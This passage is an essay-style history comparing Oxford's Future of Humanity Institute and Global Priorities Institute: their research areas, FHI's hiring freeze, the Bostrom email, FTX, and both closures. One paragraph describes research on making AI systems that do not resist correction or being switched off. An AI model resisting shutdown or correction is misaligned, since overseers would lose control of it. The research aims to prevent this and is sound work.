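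The solution is to suppose that the present is unusually dangerous. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving the present century would be worth about 10,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by the same two points would add about 200. The argument therefore depends on whether risk will fall steeply and stay low. "Existential Risk and Growth" offers a reason to think it will, but the 2020 version did not persuade Thorstad, because the gravest risks seem to come from new technology rather than consumption. The 2024 version partly answers this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly, but its conclusion still requires safety measures to outpace the danger.

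A second paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), disputed the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people, and discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one of the idea's main defences. Thorstad argued that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that more computing power brings less than proportional gains in intelligence. These are reasons to expect diminishing returns, but improving AI systems could add to the research effort fast enough to offset them. Thorstad had to rely on comparisons with other technologies because AI then did little AI research.

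GPI researchers also criticised one another. MacAskill doubted that the present is the most influential time in history, and Mogensen published a reply. GPI made Thorstad an affiliate after he left for Vanderbilt University, and he co-edited its main collection on longtermism.

### Separate subjects

Of the two institutes, only FHI published work on biosecurity. Its researchers studied how to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, compiled a record of past laboratory escapes, and helped estimate which government measures had slowed Covid-19. FHI also published a proposal by Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis for a British institute for biological security.

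The two institutes overlapped almost as little on AI governance. FHI's governance team worked on malicious uses of AI, China's AI industry, and a "windfall clause" by which companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits. The team was FHI's largest until it left the University in 2021. GPI had no such team, although Greaves co-wrote a 2024 paper with Markus Anderljung of GovAI on how societies can adapt to advanced AI.

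The division was less clear in technical AI safety. FHI's Stuart Armstrong had worked since 2010 on designing AI systems that would not resist correction or interruption. GPI's Elliott Thornley took up the same problem later, when FHI was closing or had closed, using tools from decision theory. Thornley proposed training AI agents to have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to avoid being switched off. Thornley and colleagues tried the idea on simple simulated agents.

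Economics was specific to GPI, whose publication list has more than 40 economics papers on subjects such as population decline, how much weight to give future benefits, and how officials respond to evidence. FHI's nearest equivalent was its insurance project with Amlin.

Most of GPI's decision theory also came from people with no post at FHI, but some of the problems they studied came from Bostrom. In "Pascal's mugging" (2009), a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in return for a wallet. However unlikely the promise is, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. GPI's researchers wrote a series of papers on whether to accept such reasoning. Hayden Wilkinson defended it, while others looked for a way to avoid it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas also described the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one member of a group can act for all,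 and the member who most overestimates the value of acting is likely to do so. Nine years later, Caviola and colleagues studied the psychology of unilateral decisions.

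## Testimony and official statements: how each institute fared

From 2020 FHI could rarely hire or raise money, and it lost staff until it closed in April 2024. GPI belonged to the same faculty and soon shared FHI's building, but it kept hiring and stayed open about 15 months longer. It gave no public reason for closing. Former FHI staff have talked at length about what went wrong there, while the University has commented in only a few sentences.

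| Year | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The faculty freezes hiring and fundraising | Four postdocs arrive in autumn |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves; Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns | Two more postdocs arrive; 15 full-time researchers by late in the year |
| 2022 | Staff numbers fall back to their 2017 level; FHI loses control of its website | A seventh postdoc arrives in January |
| 2023 | The University suspends Bostrom from January to August; the faculty decides not to renew contracts | Eva Vivalt becomes director early in the year |
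| 2024 | Closes on 16 April | Publishes separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology; Vivalt resigns |
| 2025 | | Closes at the end of July |

### The freeze and GPI's growth, 2020 to 2022

Sandberg dates the freeze to 2020 and attributes it to the faculty. Ough dates it to late 2020, attributes it to the University, and writes that it shocked FHI's staff. The exact terms are unclear because both accounts rely on people from FHI. The freeze had exceptions. FHI sometimes negotiated a temporary suspension, and Open Philanthropy kept paying for FHI's offices through the charity CEA.

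FHI was not short of money, since it still had much of its 2018 grant, but it could no longer replace people who left. Its contracts usually lasted no more than three years, and it extended perhaps 30% of them. At that rate, an institute of 40 people that could not recruit would have about 12 left after three years, even if nobody resigned. The real numbers will have differed because the hiring freeze eased at times and some people did resign, but the freeze could empty FHI without any dismissals.

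GPI was recruiting at the same time. Its first two full-time postdocs in economics, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived in autumn 2020 with the philosophers Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. A hiring round that autumn brought in three more philosophers between August 2021 and January 2022, including Adam Bales, who later became acting director. GPI's online workshops in 2020–21 drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from elsewhere. When its research manager resigned, however, GPI had to postpone a project to measure its progress until it could find a successor.

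FHI's largest team, the AI governance programme that Allan Dafoe had set up in 2017, left in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left the University "to escape bureaucratic restrictions". Some of the fall in FHI's numbers therefore reflects a team that carried on elsewhere, as GovAI.

Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt praised his intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who communicated too little with staff. Cotton-Barratt also thought Bostrom had harmed FHI by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the University. The letter is useful evidence because Cotton-Barratt wrote it at the time, for colleagues, hoping to improve FHI. It eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough the letter was well-meaning but "set us back administratively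 by about a year".

FHI's reputation outside Oxford was still growing. In 2021 its researchers helped write a report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations. Several junior researchers went on secondment to advise the government on technology.

Meanwhile the institute was losing the people who ran it. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. FHI then had only as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. In 2022 FHI also lost the ability to update its website, though Sandberg does not explain why.

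### From 2023 to the two closures

For a few months in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed likely to help as a new donor. He was planning large gifts to longtermist projects, and many people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled to see him in the Bahamas. FTX collapsed in November (Ough gives October). Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers, and the scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of organisations close to it, including FHI.

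In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Bostrom released the email himself on 9 January with an apology repudiating it. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology too. The University suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

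Over these years FHI's senior staff looked for a way to save the institute. They considered appointing a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom directed its research. They also considered joining an Oxford college or leaving the University, though staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and they discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. None of these plans succeeded. Some staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

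In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a University IT worker who told him to return his computer. After the closure, University staff barred the other organisations in Trajan House from using FHI's empty room.

GPI, by contrast, was still expanding into new subjects. Greaves was still its director in June 2022, but by early 2023 Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, had taken over. The best evidence for the date is Vivalt's comment of 1 December 2024 on the Global Priorities Institute's *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (2024), which mentions arriving "almost two years ago". In that time GPI had made a few hires in psychology and on AI. Psychology had become one of its three core subjects, with its own research agenda. After supporting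 GPI in February 2023, Open Philanthropy had also given it two more grants, totalling £2,395,000, for operating costs.

One reader of the new agendas wondered how GPI could widen its scope on what looked like a shrinking budget. Open Philanthropy's website showed no grant to GPI in the previous year, GPI had not run its fellowship programme in 2024, and postdoc hiring appeared to be on hold. Vivalt called this picture misleading because GPI had other funders and a grant could pay for work many years ahead. GPI had skipped the fellowship mainly because it took so much of its researchers' time and a rarer, more selective version would keep most of the benefit. The reader accepted the correction about funding. Vivalt conceded that money was "not as free as it was previously" and did not address postdoc hiring.

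In the same reply, Vivalt announced that she was resigning for personal reasons and that Bales would be acting director. GPI closed eight months later.

### Why FHI closed

A University spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review, but gave no reason for the decision. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had explained the closure to FHI by saying that the University lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. No one from the faculty appears to have publicly explained the freeze or the closure.

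The capacity explanation is plausible for 2020, when FHI was at its largest and wanted to hire quickly in many disciplines. By late 2023, FHI was much smaller and should have been easier to manage, but it had also lost most of its own administrators, so the faculty had to do more of the remaining work. The freeze may therefore have helped create the shortage that the University later gave as its reason.

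There is good evidence that the University's rules harmed FHI's work. Releasing one small grant took 308 emails, but FHI did get the money. A forecasting project led by Jan Kulveit fared worse. During the first wave of Covid-19, FHI researchers had set up a website that reached 10,000 users a day, and they advised officials from several governments. Kulveit wanted to produce longer-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave, and philanthropists offered to pay. According to Ough, the University found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, and no one knows how useful the forecasts would have been.

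But bureaucracy alone cannot explain why the two institutes fared so differently, because GPI worked under the same faculty and University rules and still appointed seven postdocs at about the time of FHI's freeze. Those appointments also make it unlikely that FHI was simply caught in a general pandemic hiring freeze. GPI's hires were probably easier for the faculty to handle because they came a few at a time and mostly had conventional academic records in philosophy or economics. FHI wanted more people, more quickly, from more fields, and Sandberg complains that it could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background.

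FHI also made itself difficult to work with. Its staff annoyed the University by using Gmail instead of Outlook and by travelling without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These offences were trivial, but they seem to have been part of a long pattern. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He was probably describing the early 2010s, because he later became the founding executive director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, which started in 2012.

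Given that early date, relations were probably already poor when a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. Several FHI staff told Ough that they worsened after his arrival, which may well be true. Timpson declined to comment. Sandberg admits FHI's failings in university politics and also thinks it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. By most accounts Bostrom spent little time on the faculty. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and the request was badly received.

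It is unclear whether the faculty was hostile to FHI's subject or to effective altruism. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. A former CEA employee thought that the University disliked effective altruism because of personal grudges. In an EA Forum discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford, saying that some of FHI's research had become a form of activism and citing its proposal for a British institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists at universities routinely recommend policies, many of them more controversial than that one.

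GPI is strong evidence that there was no ban on the whole field. It was at least as close to effective altruism as FHI, and it studied existential risk, AI and the far future. In March 2025, less than a year after closing FHI, Oxford accepted £4.25 million for research on AI governance. The faculty could still have disliked FHI's style of research while accepting similar topics from GPI, whose staff wrote for philosophy and economics journals.

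The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed, so neither FTX nor the email can explain it. Another commenter in the same discussion, who had been consulted in a review of FHI's position at Oxford before the email became public, described relations at that time as already "highly dysfunctional". When Bostrom asked whether the email had affected the decision to close FHI, the University said that it had not. That may be true, but after clearing him the University had good reason to say so either way. The suspension also harmed FHI because Bostrom could not negotiate on its behalf for about seven months, and University officials reportedly refused to discuss its future with his staff because that was a matter for the director. The faculty made its decision on contracts within a few months of his return.

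The most likely explanation is that FHI had a bad relationship with its faculty for years, and that rapid growth made the relationship more damaging to both sides. The freeze then drove out the people who might have repaired it. The scandals probably made FHI harder to rescue, but it was already in serious decline. This account relies heavily on former staff, and the faculty's records could change it.

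### Why GPI closed

In its closing statement, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) records its closure in half a sentence and adds that a community of interested researchers will continue to explore its questions. The staff of the Future of Humanity Institute complained in their closing statement of "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, but GPI's statement contains no such complaint. GPI may have had no quarrel with the faculty, or its staff may only have been more tactful.

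Money is one possible cause of GPI's closure, but the timing is suggestive at most. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant of June 2021 ended at about the time GPI closed, but Open Philanthropy gave GPI more money in 2023 and afterwards, and Vivalt said that GPI had other funders. Vivalt's resignation may also have mattered, since GPI lost its second director after about two years and had arranged only an acting replacement.

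GPI's strategy had changed as well. Vivalt described its economics and psychology teams as "stubs" and said most of the work they supported took place at other universities. Academics rarely leave permanent jobs to join an institute, so Vivalt thought GPI could achieve more by giving them ideas and bringing them together. She took the spread of global priorities research to other universities as a sign that the field had matured. This kind of success may make a large staff at Oxford harder to justify. However, Vivalt expected the network of outside academics to be GPI's main source of influence, and gave no hint that GPI was about to close.

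### Where the staff went

Bostrom became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to a commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* who had checked his website. Ord stayed at Oxford, moving to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that aims to build safe AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, continued to work on AI governance and strategy.

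Others had left well before the institute closed. Jan Leike, for example, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic. Ough found other former staff at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

GPI's researchers seem to have stayed closer to universities. Greaves is a professor of philosophy at Oxford, according to Rutgers' *Hilary Greaves*. Thorstad had already left for Vanderbilt, while Butlin went to Eleos AI. GPI lists 14 placements from its predoctoral programme in economics, all at universities or business schools. This is partly because the programme prepared people for doctoral study. GPI published no similar list for its postdocs.

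The Forethought Foundation closed in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. MacAskill then co-founded Forethought Research, a separate organisation that is presumably the Forethought that still had offices in Trajan House in 2026.
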